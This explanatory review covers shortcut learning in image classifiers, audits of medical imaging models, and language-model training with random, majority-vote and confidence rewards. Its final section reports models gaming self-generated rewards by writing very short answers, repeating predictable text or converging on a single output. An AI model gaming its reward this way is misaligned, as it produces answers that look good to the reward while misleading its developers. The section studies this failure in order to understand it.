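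A simpler remedy is to draw training images from each group equally often. This reached 88.0% accuracy in the worst group on Waterbirds, so most of the improvement there came from balancing the groups. On MultiNLI, equal sampling reached 64.8% in the worst group, slightly below ordinary training at 66.4%, while group DRO reached 77.7%. Both equal sampling and group DRO require someone to record the cue for every training example.

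### Retraining the last layer

An image classifier turns each picture into a long list of numbers, called features, and its last layer takes a weighted sum of these to produce an answer. The network trained with backgrounds that always matched had a worst-group accuracy of 38.4%, but it scored 94.0% when the backgrounds were grey. Kirichenko and colleagues concluded that it had learned what the birds looked like, but that its last layer gave too much weight to the backgrounds.

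Kirichenko and colleagues' method, deep feature reweighting, first trains a network in the ordinary way, then replaces the last layer and trains only that layer on a small set of images in which all four groups are the same size. They took these images from the validation set, the data kept back for choosing between models, because reusing the training images worked less well. To balance the groups, they kept every image from the smallest group and a random selection from the others. They repeated the selection and last-layer training ten times and averaged the resulting weights. The method reached a worst-group accuracy of 92.9% on Waterbirds.

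Simplicity bias and gradient starvation explain why a network doesn't use the core feature, but the feature may still be present inside the network. Kirichenko and colleagues found further evidence of this using images with a simple digit in the top half and the core feature, a harder picture, in the bottom half. When the digit always agreed with the label in training, networks scored 0% in the worst group. Training a new last layer still recovered the core feature with high accuracy when the bottom half showed another digit or a piece of clothing. It was less successful with photographs of cars and trucks unless a few training images had a digit that didn't match the label.

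The Waterbirds experiments used networks already trained on ImageNet. When Joshi and colleagues repeated them with networks trained from scratch, retraining the last layer gave a worst-group accuracy of only 50.8%. None of the repairs they tried did better than about 52%, and random guessing would give 50% in every group. The repairs seem to have reduced the networks' reliance on backgrounds without giving them much ability to recognise birds. In the original experiments, that ability came mostly from the training on ImageNet, so ImageNet was also a source of outside information.

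Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tested last-layer retraining on medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* They found that it can improve performance on the worst group but that the resulting model remains susceptible to spurious correlations.

### Inferring the groups

Recording the background of every training image takes a lot of work. Liu and colleagues' method, Just Train Twice, uses a first network's mistakes instead. It trains this network for a limited time, so that the network doesn't memorise everything, and collects the training images that the network misclassifies. If the network relies on backgrounds, these will mostly be images of birds on backgrounds unusual for their type. The method then adds extra copies of these images to the training set and trains a second network.

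Spare, a method from 2023, infers the groups by dividing the images in each class according to the network's outputs early in training, when a strong cue largely determines those outputs. Another method looks for the division of the data on which the first network most violates the invariance condition that invariant risk minimisation tries to satisfy.

A first network's mistakes are an imperfect guide, since it may misclassify a picture because the bird is hard to see or the label is wrong. Extra copies of a mislabelled picture would make the second network worse. Joshi and colleagues found that methods of this kind struggle to detect subtler cues, and that group DRO is sensitive to even a small share of wrong labels.

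The table compares the worst-group accuracies originally reported on Waterbirds with those from Joshi and colleagues' reruns. "Pretrained" refers to networks already trained on ImageNet.

| Method | Reported | Rerun, pretrained | Rerun, from nothing | Where it needs background labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.9% | 74.9% | 10.3% | Nowhere |
| Just Train Twice | 86.7% | 83.1% | 15.7% | Validation images, to choose the model |
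| Spare | 89.8% | 91.6% | 50.6% | Validation images, to choose the model |
| Group DRO | 86.0% to 91.4% | 85.7% | 50.7% | All training images, and validation images to choose the model |
| Last-layer retraining | 92.9% | 90.6% | 50.8% | Validation images, to retrain the last layer and choose the model |

Results from ordinary training, the baseline for these repairs, vary more than the table suggests. Joshi and colleagues got anything from 65.7% to 80.1% with pretrained networks, depending on choices such as when to stop training and whether to alter the images at random. A repair can therefore look more effective than it is if it is compared with ordinary training that used poor settings.

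The last column matters because every method has settings, such as how long to train the first network or how many copies to add. Researchers try many combinations of these and keep the model with the best worst-group accuracy on the validation set, which they can calculate only if they know each image's background. Choosing a model is easier on Waterbirds because its validation set is balanced like its test set. Sagawa and colleagues warn that in practice the validation set might be as skewed as the training data, which would make the choice harder and less reliable.

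In *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026) chose between models without these labels, using accuracy on the worse of the two classes and ignoring the background. Just Train Twice then reached only 71.2%, compared with 69.1% for ordinary training. Differences in how the two teams ran the method could explain some of the fall from the original 86.7%. But Joshi and colleagues reached 83.1% in an independent rerun that used the labels, so most of the fall probably comes from choosing the model without them.

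### Cues that nobody has thought of

One objection is that these repairs work only for cues someone has already thought of. If 95% of the waterbirds also had a photographer's signature in the corner, whatever the background, and 95% of the landbirds had none, balancing the backgrounds would leave the signature as good a predictor as before. Even someone who knew about both cues would have to balance eight groups instead of four, and only about three of the 56 waterbirds on land would lack a signature.

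Gourabathina and colleagues prove a limited version of the objection. For any division of the data into two or more groups, there is at least one group whose omission from group DRO has one of two results. Either the ordinarily trained model was already among the best solutions to the problem without that group, or one of those best solutions does worse on the omitted group than the ordinarily trained model. The reason is that the objective doesn't directly penalize errors on a group it leaves out. The result doesn't imply that every omitted group will do worse.

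Their experiments show that partial knowledge of the groups can greatly improve or seriously reduce accuracy in the worst group. One task was to detect toxic online comments, with groups defined by the identities that the comments mention. When the researchers chose models using only one identity at a time, group DRO's accuracy in the worst of all the groups was between 62.9% and 66.7%, compared with 48.0% for ordinary training. But on records of heart patients, with only age known, invariant risk minimisation scored 44.8% in the worst group, compared with 91.1% for ordinary training.

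A rough idea of the cue may be enough for group DRO to help. In a blond-hair recognition task, Sagawa and colleagues replaced the gender labels with labels for lipstick and four irrelevant properties, such as glasses. Worst-group accuracy was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with gender labels and 37.8% with ordinary training. This only works if someone can guess the cue well enough to record something related to it.

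The best reply to the objection is that a repair needs cases in which the cue gives the wrong answer, with their correct answers, but doesn't need to be told what the cue is. MARLA, proposed by Gourabathina and colleagues, looks for such cases by measuring how little probability an ordinary model gives to the correct labels of images it wasn't trained on. It then finds the combinations of features that vary most among the images whose correct labels received low probabilities, and corrects the model's answers only along those combinations.

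MARLA reached a worst-group accuracy of 90.1% on Waterbirds without any background labels, but the standard validation set still supplied some outside information, because it has half of each class on the wrong background. A model that relies on backgrounds will do badly on both classes there, so even selecting models by class accuracy alone will tend to rule it out. MARLA's result on CelebA, where it raised worst-group accuracy from 57.6% to 82.8%, is better evidence because that validation set isn't artificially balanced.

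Methods that learn from a classifier's mistakes can't find any if the cue is always right in the available data. If every waterbird in the collection is on water, there is no misclassified waterbird on land to copy or to give more weight, so someone has to obtain new cases. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) does this with an image generator. The generator changes a picture until the classifier changes its answer, and a teacher then judges whether the property that matters has changed. For example, the generator might turn a picture of a blond woman into one of a blond man, and the classifier might then answer "not blond". The teacher would reject this answer because the hair is still blond. The altered picture is then added to the training set with its original label, and the classifier is retrained.

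The teacher doesn't need to know the cue in advance, but must be able to recognise the core feature. Bender and colleagues also use the teacher to choose the final model. They measure how often the teacher accepts the changes on validation images, because ordinary validation accuracy can miss a shortcut. They report better results than competing methods on five datasets, including microscope images of tissue from different hospitals. Some of their experiments used an "oracle" teacher, a second model trained on additional data without the spurious correlation. Such experiments are easy to repeat, but anyone with those data could also use them to train the classifier directly. The method is most useful with a human teacher, and it helps only with cues that the generator can alter.

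Robots can get new cases by attempting the task. Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, describes a way to trace a robot's successes and failures back to the human demonstrations that most influenced them, so that developers can decide which demonstrations to keep. One set of experiments deals with spurious correlations in the demonstrations. For example, if the way people took a book from a shelf was correlated with the background colour, a robot trained on their demonstrations might choose the wrong way to extract a book when the background changed. Whether the book comes off the shelf is grounded feedback. Developers can record a failure without suspecting the background colour, but the attempts must include backgrounds that mislead the robot.

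Yang and colleagues tested whether a model can learn from known cues to resist unknown ones. They trained two models on generated pictures containing some of their 124 cues, then tested them on questions with cues left out of that training. Qwen-2.5-7B improved from 35.2% to 78.4%, and Llama-3.2-11B from 41.6% to 80.0%. Simply warning models about misleading features helped less. GPT-4o, for example, rose from 16.1% to 41.9%. The gains from training are large, although each test used only about 25 questions.

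Yang and colleagues suggest that the models learned to use the whole picture. But in every training picture of this kind, the answer suggested by the most striking object was wrong. The models may instead have learned to avoid that answer, which would be a new shortcut. This would also explain why Llama's accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 73.4% to about 56%, since the obvious answer to an ordinary question is usually right. With these figures, the extra training would improve Llama's overall accuracy only if more than about 30% of the questions it was asked contained a misleading cue.

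## Audits of models trained on real-world data

Yang and colleagues had to work backwards from GPT-4o's mistakes to find the cues that misled it, because nobody had planted them. Audits of other models trained on ordinary data do the same. Auditors can test a model on data from an outside source (external validation) or score it separately on subgroups of the test set. They can also alter the inputs to see whether its answers change, or search its internal representations for information that the task doesn't require.

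Many of the best-documented audits concern medical images. Hospitals take the same kinds of images with different machines, patients and routines, so testing a model at a second hospital can show whether it relies on correlations specific to the first. These audits usually measure performance by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the disease than to a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

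### Pneumonia models and the hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained the same kind of network on images from NIH, Mount Sinai or both, and used the Indiana images only for testing. The table gives the AUC on images not used in training.

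| Trained on | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai combined | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Both single-hospital models did significantly worse at the other large hospital than at their own. Neither did significantly worse in Indiana, but only 39 of the 3,807 Indiana images were labelled as pneumonia, so this test could easily have missed a real decline.

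The model trained on both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on the combined test images, but only 0.733 and 0.805 on the two hospitals separately. The combined figure was higher because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% of the NIH images. If you pick one image with pneumonia and one without from the combined set, about three times out of four the first is from Mount Sinai and the second is from NIH. A rule that ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image gets all those pairs right without any information about the lungs. Zech and colleagues calculated that this rule alone has an AUC of 0.861.

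A network trained to identify which hospital an image came from was right for 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai images. One clue was the metal token that technicians place in the picture to mark the patient's left or right side. But the token wasn't necessary, since most regions of an NIH image were enough on their own to identify the source with at least 95% certainty.

This shows that a pneumonia model could use the hospital as a cue. To test whether one does, Zech and colleagues selected groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals. They trained a new model on each group.

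| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC on the two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the models did on images from the two training hospitals, but they did not improve in Indiana. The Indiana figures are too imprecise to establish that the unbalanced models became worse there. In the original experiment, the model trained on both hospitals had a higher AUC in Indiana than either of the other models. Combining the hospitals may therefore have done little harm to the model while making its test score very misleading. When Zech and colleagues set the threshold to catch 95% of pneumonia cases, the model correctly cleared 71% of the patients without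 pneumonia in the combined test set, but only 23% in Indiana.

A model trained and tested at a single hospital can still have this problem. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with 100% accuracy, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were stored with black and white reversed. Zech and colleagues noticed this only when they looked through the images afterwards.

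### Collapsed lungs with and without a drain

In a pneumothorax, air collects between the lung and the chest wall and the lung collapses. The usual treatment is a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out and is easy to see on an X-ray. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) audited a model that Zech had trained on the NIH images. A radiologist reviewed its errors and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed had no drain. The team then recorded which pneumothorax cases in the test set had a drain.

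The model's AUC was 0.87 overall, but 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. Because 80% of the cases had a drain, the overall AUC mostly reflected patients whom doctors had already diagnosed and treated. An untreated pneumothorax can be fatal, while a treated one is usually harmless, so the model did worst on the patients who most needed a diagnosis.

A performance gap between subgroups doesn't prove that a model uses a shortcut. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also examined a hip fracture model that detected 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of subtle ones, which are harder to see. Collapsed lungs without a drain might also be harder to see, and the team suspected that these cases were labeled less accurately. Repeating the test with the drains digitally removed from the images would better separate these explanations.

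*Slicing Through Bias* (2024) provides further evidence that chest drains affect the performance of pneumothorax models. Earlier studies had found that these models performed differently for men and women, and drains were not equally common in the two groups. The difference in performance was statistically significant with the natural distribution of drains (p < 0.001), but not after the researchers balanced the data by drain (p > 0.1). This suggests that differences in treatment explained part of the gap between the sexes, though a non-significant result doesn't prove that the gap disappeared.

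### COVID-19 and the limits of external validation

Early in the pandemic, many research teams trained models to detect COVID-19 using X-rays of infected patients from one source and of uninfected patients from another. In such a dataset, any consistent difference between the sources predicts the diagnosis perfectly. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) reproduced this approach with 408 positive images, mostly from figures in scientific papers, and 112,120 negative images from the NIH. Its second dataset has 1,596 positive and 96,270 negative images, all from the Valencia region of Spain.

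Models trained on the first dataset did well on new images from it but lost half of their predictive performance on the Spanish images. Models trained on the Spanish data also did well on new images from their own dataset and badly on the other. Collecting all the images in one region did not prevent the problem, possibly because the negative images came from a single hospital and the positive ones from several, at different times.

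Poor results on outside data can have causes other than shortcuts. *Assessment of a deep learning model for COVID-19 classification on chest radiographs* retested a model on a larger and more recent set of images, and the model's AUC on standard X-rays fell from 0.76 to 0.67. By then some patients had been vaccinated, and the severity of their disease may also have differed. DeGrave and colleagues tested some other explanations for the drop in their own study. Performance still dropped when they used simpler networks, and when they changed the labels so that a Spanish image counted as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it.

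They also edited the images. Replacing the left or right marker in a negative image with one from a positive image raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and the reverse swap lowered them. The effect was significantly larger than from swapping random patches of the same size. Moving the collarbones to the top edge of the image also raised the odds, which suggests that the models used how patients were positioned. These edits are stronger evidence than the failure in a new hospital because they show that changing particular cues changes the prediction.

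The difference in positioning was present in both datasets, so a model could use it and still do well on outside data. DeGrave and colleagues also found that, in both datasets, networks could recognise a patient's sex and whether the X-ray beam had entered from the front or the back. They concluded that only a minority of the models' performance came from real signs of disease, because half of the performance disappeared on outside data and cues common to both datasets probably explain part of the rest. This is plausible, but nobody measured how large that part was.

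External validation detects only the shortcuts that fail at the new site. Testing on another hospital's archive would probably have missed the chest drain shortcut, because doctors everywhere use drains to treat collapsed lungs. The association breaks down when the model is used on patients arriving in an emergency department rather than patients already under treatment, even within one hospital.

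### Beer, beans and knee X-rays

In 2024, Brandon Hill, Frances Koback and Peter Schilling of Dartmouth Health trained networks to predict from knee X-rays which patients avoided beer or refried beans. They deliberately chose a task whose answer shouldn't have been in the images. According to Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer*, they used more than 25,000 X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, which also recorded what its participants ate and drank. Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability* gives the AUCs as 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans. Some news reports turned these into accuracies of 73% and 63%, but an AUC isn't the percentage of patients that a model classifies correctly.

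ZME Science reports that networks identified patients' sex from the X-rays with 98.7% accuracy, the clinical site with 98.2% and their race with 92.1%. They could also identify the machine's manufacturer and the year of the X-ray. In *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis*, a related study of the same collection, Koback, Hill and colleagues (2024) found that patients' characteristics and medical outcomes varied significantly between clinical centres. Recognising the centre could therefore help a model predict an outcome without any information about the knee.

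The researchers tried to remove differences between sites and manufacturers, but the models still found other patterns. Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* describes these attempts as "only marginally successful". According to Hill, a network prevented from using one cue will learn another that it previously ignored. Gradient starvation, in which a strong cue slows the learning of weaker ones, would produce this behaviour.

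Ocean State Media's *Dartmouth Study Shows AI Could Be ‘Double-Edged Sword’ in Medical Research* states that the models used race, gender, city and scanner to decide who drank beer. The researchers were more careful in a passage that Health Imaging quotes, writing that a model's ability to learn such a variable "merely establishes potential" and doesn't prove that the model uses it for another task.

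A model with real understanding could still make these predictions, although Fraser (2026), in *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism*, argues that it could not. Suppose that a population has equal numbers of men and women, and that 60% of the men and 35% of the women drink beer. Anyone who could tell a man's knee from a woman's could then predict beer drinking with an AUC of about 0.63. A doctor who knew these figures would be right to use them, as long as they did not conclude that drinking beer affects the knee.

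The experiment also does not show that a network trained to detect arthritis in the same X-rays would be wrong. Arthritis is visible in the joint, so that network would have a core feature to learn, whereas the model that predicted beer drinking had only cues. We would have to audit the arthritis network to find out what it uses.

The study is more informative about research that claims to find new signs of disease in images. If someone reported that knee X-rays from this collection predict depression with an AUC of 0.65, the result for beans would be a useful comparison. A network might reach a similar score from site, sex, race and equipment alone, without using any information from the joint. Researchers could routinely make this comparison by training the same network to predict an implausible target in the same patients. It would be inexact, because these cues might predict depression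 better or worse than they predict diet.

### When the cue is legitimate evidence

A cue like this can also be sound medical evidence. Hospitals use portable X-ray machines for patients who are too unstable to go to the radiology department, and these patients may well be more likely to have pneumonia. A model that raises its estimate when it detects a portable machine isn't necessarily making an error. Radiologists also use a patient's history, and Zech and colleagues note that an X-ray alone isn't enough to diagnose pneumonia.

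Whether the cue helps depends partly on what the doctor already knows. Suppose a doctor thinks a very ill patient has a 50% chance of pneumonia, and a model reports evidence that multiplies the odds by four. If a factor of two comes from real signs in the lungs and another factor of two comes from the portable machine, the doctor has already taken the second factor into account. The correct estimate is 67%, but the doctor will arrive at 80%. A fully automatic system with no other information about the patient would not have this problem, provided that the link between portable machines and pneumonia held wherever people used the system.

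Timing also matters, because the portable machine is there before the diagnosis and the chest drain is inserted in response to it. A model that detects drains might be reasonable for counting patients who have already been treated, but it can't help decide who needs a drain.

A model may perform differently for two groups of patients because the groups have different diseases, not because it relies on group membership. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) controls for this by giving every demographic group the same mixture of findings and labels before comparing them.

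### Recent audits and detection tools

That study audited both general and medical vision-language models, which take images and text as input. The models were accurate on average but failed on particular findings. The labels in the NIH collection came from written reports and nobody had checked them image by image, so the researchers repeated their main test on images in which a radiologist had outlined each pneumothorax. This makes bad labels a less likely explanation, but a model could still fail on one finding because it lacked suitable training examples rather than because it used a shortcut.

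Other recent work tests the detection methods. *Mask of Truth* covers parts of medical images and measures how well networks still perform. On chest X-rays, this gave strong evidence that networks could use regions irrelevant to the diagnosis. On photographs of the eye used to detect glaucoma, the AUC gave no sign of a shortcut, but further analysis suggested that there might be one. According to the study, explanation maps, which show the regions that most influenced an answer, can highlight the correct region even when the network is using the wrong feature within it. DeGrave and colleagues recommended requiring explanation methods before clinical use, but these maps alone can't provide enough assurance.

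Automatic searches for weak subgroups also have a mixed record. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues grouped images by the network's internal features and looked for groups with high error rates. In the pneumothorax data, drains appeared in 17% of the images in the high-error group and 84% of those in the low-error group, so the method would have led an auditor to them. In a collection of bone and joint X-rays, it failed to separate two subgroups that the team already knew about, even though the model performed very differently on them: images with metal implants (AUC 0.98) and images with degenerative disease (AUC 0.76).

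*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) offers a reason why such searches fail. Training encourages networks to discard variation that doesn't help with the task, so images with a technical fault may not form a group in the network's features even if the fault causes errors. This is more of a problem for faults such as blur than for shortcuts, because training encourages a network to keep cues that predict the label. Splitting the data by recorded properties avoids this problem only if someone recorded the fault.

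The most direct test of detection tools comes from Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026), in *ShortKit-ML*, a software package that combines more than 20 methods. Most of them examine embeddings, the lists of numbers that a network computes from each image. The package looks for cases in which

$$I(E;A\mid Y) > 0$$

where $E$ is the embedding, $A$ an attribute such as sex and $Y$ the diagnosis. In words, the embedding still contains information about the patient's sex once the diagnosis is known.

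Cajas and colleagues generated artificial embeddings with a shortcut of known strength and ran 12 detectors on them. The strength is the number of standard deviations separating two groups of patients.

| Strength of the shortcut | Detectors that reported one |
|---|---|
| 0 (no shortcut) | 3 of 12 always did |
| 0.2 | 5 of 12 |
| 0.5 | 7 to 8 of 12 |
| 0.8 or more | 8 of 12 |

Four detectors never reported a shortcut at any strength. They rely on information about training or predictions that the artificial data didn't contain, so their failure reflects this test, and they might perform differently on a real model. The three that reported a shortcut when there was none provide no evidence either way, which leaves five informative detectors. If the count at a strength of 0.2 includes the same three false alarms, only two of those five detected the weak shortcut. Cajas and colleagues found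 that requiring at least seven detectors to agree eliminated false alarms, but this rule would also miss the weak shortcut.

Cajas and colleagues then applied 13 detectors to networks that included RAD-DINO and MedSigLIP, two large models pretrained on medical images. On one collection of chest X-rays, six to eight detectors indicated that the embeddings contained information about sex. Without the three unreliable detectors, the count was three to five out of ten. On a second collection, it was two or three out of ten. For every network, exactly the same detectors responded to age as to race, although the two attributes divide patients very differently. Cajas and colleagues suspect that yes-or-no thresholds conceal real differences between the two attributes.

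Even a perfect detector of this kind would show only that the information is present. A pretrained network may encode a patient's sex even if the diagnostic model built on it does not use that information. The toolkit is therefore most useful for choosing which cues to investigate by editing images or balancing the data.

These results don't establish a general rate at which audits miss shortcuts. Artificial tests have a known answer but may not resemble real images. With real images, auditors can count only the misses that another method later reveals.

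### How common shortcuts are in deployed systems

None of these studies estimates how many systems in use rely on shortcuts. Zech and colleagues found that internal performance was significantly better than external performance in three of five comparisons, but all five used one type of network and the same three sources of images. DeGrave and colleagues chose a data collection method they already considered close to the worst possible. The knee researchers chose a task at which a model could succeed only by using indirect clues. Auditors have good reasons to look where they expect problems, and an audit that finds a problem makes a more interesting paper.

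Reviews of published research cover more models but usually examine them less closely. *Non-Invasive Blood Glucose Monitoring Using Machine Learning and Optical Approaches* rated 37 studies for the risk of shortcut learning, based only on the methods each study reported. Giving the model a variable such as age or body mass index as a direct input was enough for a high rating. That is a reasonable warning sign, but such a variable may be legitimate evidence, and a high rating doesn't establish that the model would fail on new patients.

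To produce an estimate for deployed systems, auditors would need a representative sample of them, including commercial products, and enough access to test each one where people use it. They would also need diagnoses established independently of the model for patients like those it is used on, which a prospective clinical trial can provide.

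## Language models trained without an outside check

The models in the audits learned from external labels, some of them flawed. Developers of language models increasingly try to train without such labels, because correct answers are expensive to collect and don't exist for unsolved problems. Researchers mostly study this approach on mathematics problems with known answers, which they can withhold during training and use afterwards to check what the model learned.

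### Rewards that replace the gold label

Reinforcement learning on such problems repeats a short cycle. The model writes several answers to each problem in a batch, and a program scores them, normally with 1 if the final answer matches the gold label and 0 if it doesn't. Training then makes answers that scored above the average for their problem more likely, and the others less likely. Most of the studies below use a version called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). If answer $y_{ij}$ to problem $x_i$ scores $r_{ij}$, then its advantage $A_{ij}$ and the problem's total push on the parameters, $g_i$, are

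$$A_{ij} = \frac{r_{ij}-\bar r_i}{s_i}, \qquad g_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{ij}\mid x_i)$$

where $\bar r_i$ is the average score for the problem, $s_i$ is either the standard deviation of the scores or simply 1, and $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives answer $y$ to problem $x$. Suppose that 4 of 16 answers are correct and $s_i$ is 1. Each correct answer has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one has −0.25. If all 16 get the same score, every advantage is zero and the problem teaches the model nothing.

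Some rewards do not compare an answer with anything outside the model. A random reward is assigned by coin toss. A majority-vote reward treats the most common answer as correct, so if 7 of the 12 wrong answers in the example agree, those 7 get the reward and training discourages the 4 correct ones. A confidence reward favours text to which the model gave a high probability.

### Gains from random rewards

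In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with random rewards. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 when the rewards were correct. Other model families gained little.

A random reward should have no consistent effect, because every answer is equally likely to score above or below average and the updates cancel out over time. As with Skinner's pigeons, any consistent change has to come from the training procedure and from tendencies the learner already had.

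Shao and colleagues proposed that the training procedure contributes to the gains through clipping, a limit on how far one batch of answers can change the model. Once a word's probability has risen by more than, say, 20%, clipping blocks further pushes upwards but still allows pushes downwards. Once it has fallen by more than 20%, clipping blocks further pushes downwards. A word that starts at 10% reaches the upper limit at 12%. A word that starts at 90% would have to reach 108%, which is impossible, so only the lower limit affects it. Random pushes therefore tend to favour words the model already chooses most of the time. Shao and colleagues reported that the gains disappeared when they switched clipping off.

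Clipping explains how a random reward can have a consistent effect, but not why strengthening a model's habits should raise its score so much, or why this happened mainly with Qwen models. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that Qwen2.5's original training data included the test problems. They gave models the first 60% of each problem's text and counted how often a model reproduced the rest word for word.

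| Test set | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave the correct answer to 53.6% of the unfinished MATH-500 problems, compared with 2.4% for Llama3.1-8B. Qwen's score fell to zero on newer problems, so it is very unlikely that the model was simply good at predicting how mathematics problems continue.

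This is convincing evidence of memorisation, but it doesn't prove that random rewards work by helping the model recall memorised answers. To test that, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems that Qwen2.5 could not have seen. On these, correct rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B, random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly damaged the model. Wu and colleagues conclude that contaminated test data, not mathematical strength, explains the earlier gains from random rewards. The comparison is slightly less conclusive than that, because the new problems are long calculations with awkward fractions, and a model could have good habits for competition problems but not for these.

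Part of the gain may come from the model getting used to the prompt format. The Qwen base models do much worse when a problem is presented in a chat format they weren't trained on. Wu and colleagues found that much of the apparent improvement only brought Qwen2.5-Math-7B back to the score it already had without that format.

The evidence that model strength matters comes mainly from other kinds of weak reward. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) replaced some gold labels with the model's own most common wrong answer. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science with up to 70% of the labels replaced, whereas Llama models got worse once 50% were replaced. But on graph puzzles, which are rare in ordinary training text, Qwen also got worse from 50%. Knowledge of the subject therefore seems to matter more than the model family.

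Rahman and colleagues tested this by training a Llama model on about 52 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of mathematical text, then on worked solutions that included the reasoning. The resulting model improved when trained with majority-vote rewards, whereas the standard Llama model had not. The extra text might have contained test problems, but exposure to it can't fully explain the improvement, because a model trained on the same text and then on solutions without the reasoning did not improve with majority-vote rewards.

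These explanations are compatible. Clipping can strengthen whatever a model already tends to do, and the score rises if the model tends to recall a memorised answer or use a sound method. Memorisation and the chat format probably explain much of the 21.4-point gain on MATH-500, but nobody has measured how much each possible cause contributed.

### Sharpening and collapse

Majority-vote and confidence rewards do depend on the model's answers. They rely on agreement or confidence as a proxy for correctness, and this often works at first. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, argue that such rewards can only sharpen what the model already believes. Suppose that a share $p$ of its answers to a problem agree with the majority. If training found the best response to the majority-vote reward, while a penalty of strength $\beta$ discouraged large changes,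 the new share would be

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

Each round multiplies the odds of the majority answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. If this factor is 2 and the model starts out giving a wrong answer 40% of the time, the correct one 35% of the time and various others the rest of the time, then after five rounds it gives the wrong answer 95.5% of the time and the correct one 2.6%. If the two starting shares had been swapped, the model would have ended up almost always right. Real training takes smaller steps than the formula assumes, so the shift is slower but goes in the same direction.

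Taking more samples doesn't correct a majority vote when the model's most likely answer is wrong. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates this error from another, in which the vote misses the model's most likely answer by chance. Extra samples reduce only the chance error. If a problem has two possible answers and the model is right 40% of the time, a majority vote is wrong about 79% of the time with 15 samples and about 95% of the time with 65.

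He et al. trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, separately on each of 25 problems, rewarding it for confidence. The model's preferred answer changed from wrong to right, or from right to wrong, on only 3 problems. On the other 22, training increased the model's confidence in its initial answer.

On a set of about 17,000 problems, rewarding a model for agreeing with its own majority answer at first worked as well as training with gold labels, and sometimes better. Then the majority-vote reward kept rising while accuracy on separate test problems fell. He et al. varied four training settings across five self-generated rewards, and nearly every run eventually got worse. Even with the most stable combination of settings they found, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

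Each reward failed in a different way that reflected what it measured. One multiplied the probabilities of all the words in an answer. Every extra word lowers the product, so the model learned to write very short answers. Two others averaged the model's uncertainty over the words, and the model learned to lower the average by repeating predictable text. Majority voting and a reward called self-certainty, which compares the model's predictions with a uniform guess over all words, declined more slowly.

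Majority voting also has an obvious shortcut, which is to give the same answer to every problem. A model that always answered 0 would receive the full reward each time. Further training would not correct it, because identical scores give every answer an advantage of zero. Rahman and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on science questions with majority voting, and it improved for a while but collapsed after 500 steps as it converged towards a single output. In their experiments, only the models specialised in mathematics improved with majority voting, and self-certainty rewards led to collapse in every setting.

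Agreement keeps rising as the model improves and then collapses, so a developer can't use the reward to decide when to stop. He and colleagues propose using the time of collapse to predict how much a model would gain from training with gold labels. They define it as the step at which fewer than 1% of the rewards are accurate. Across seven models, later collapse went with larger gains. He and colleagues describe the measure as needing no gold labels, but calculating it requires them, because an accurate reward is defined as one that matches the gold reward.

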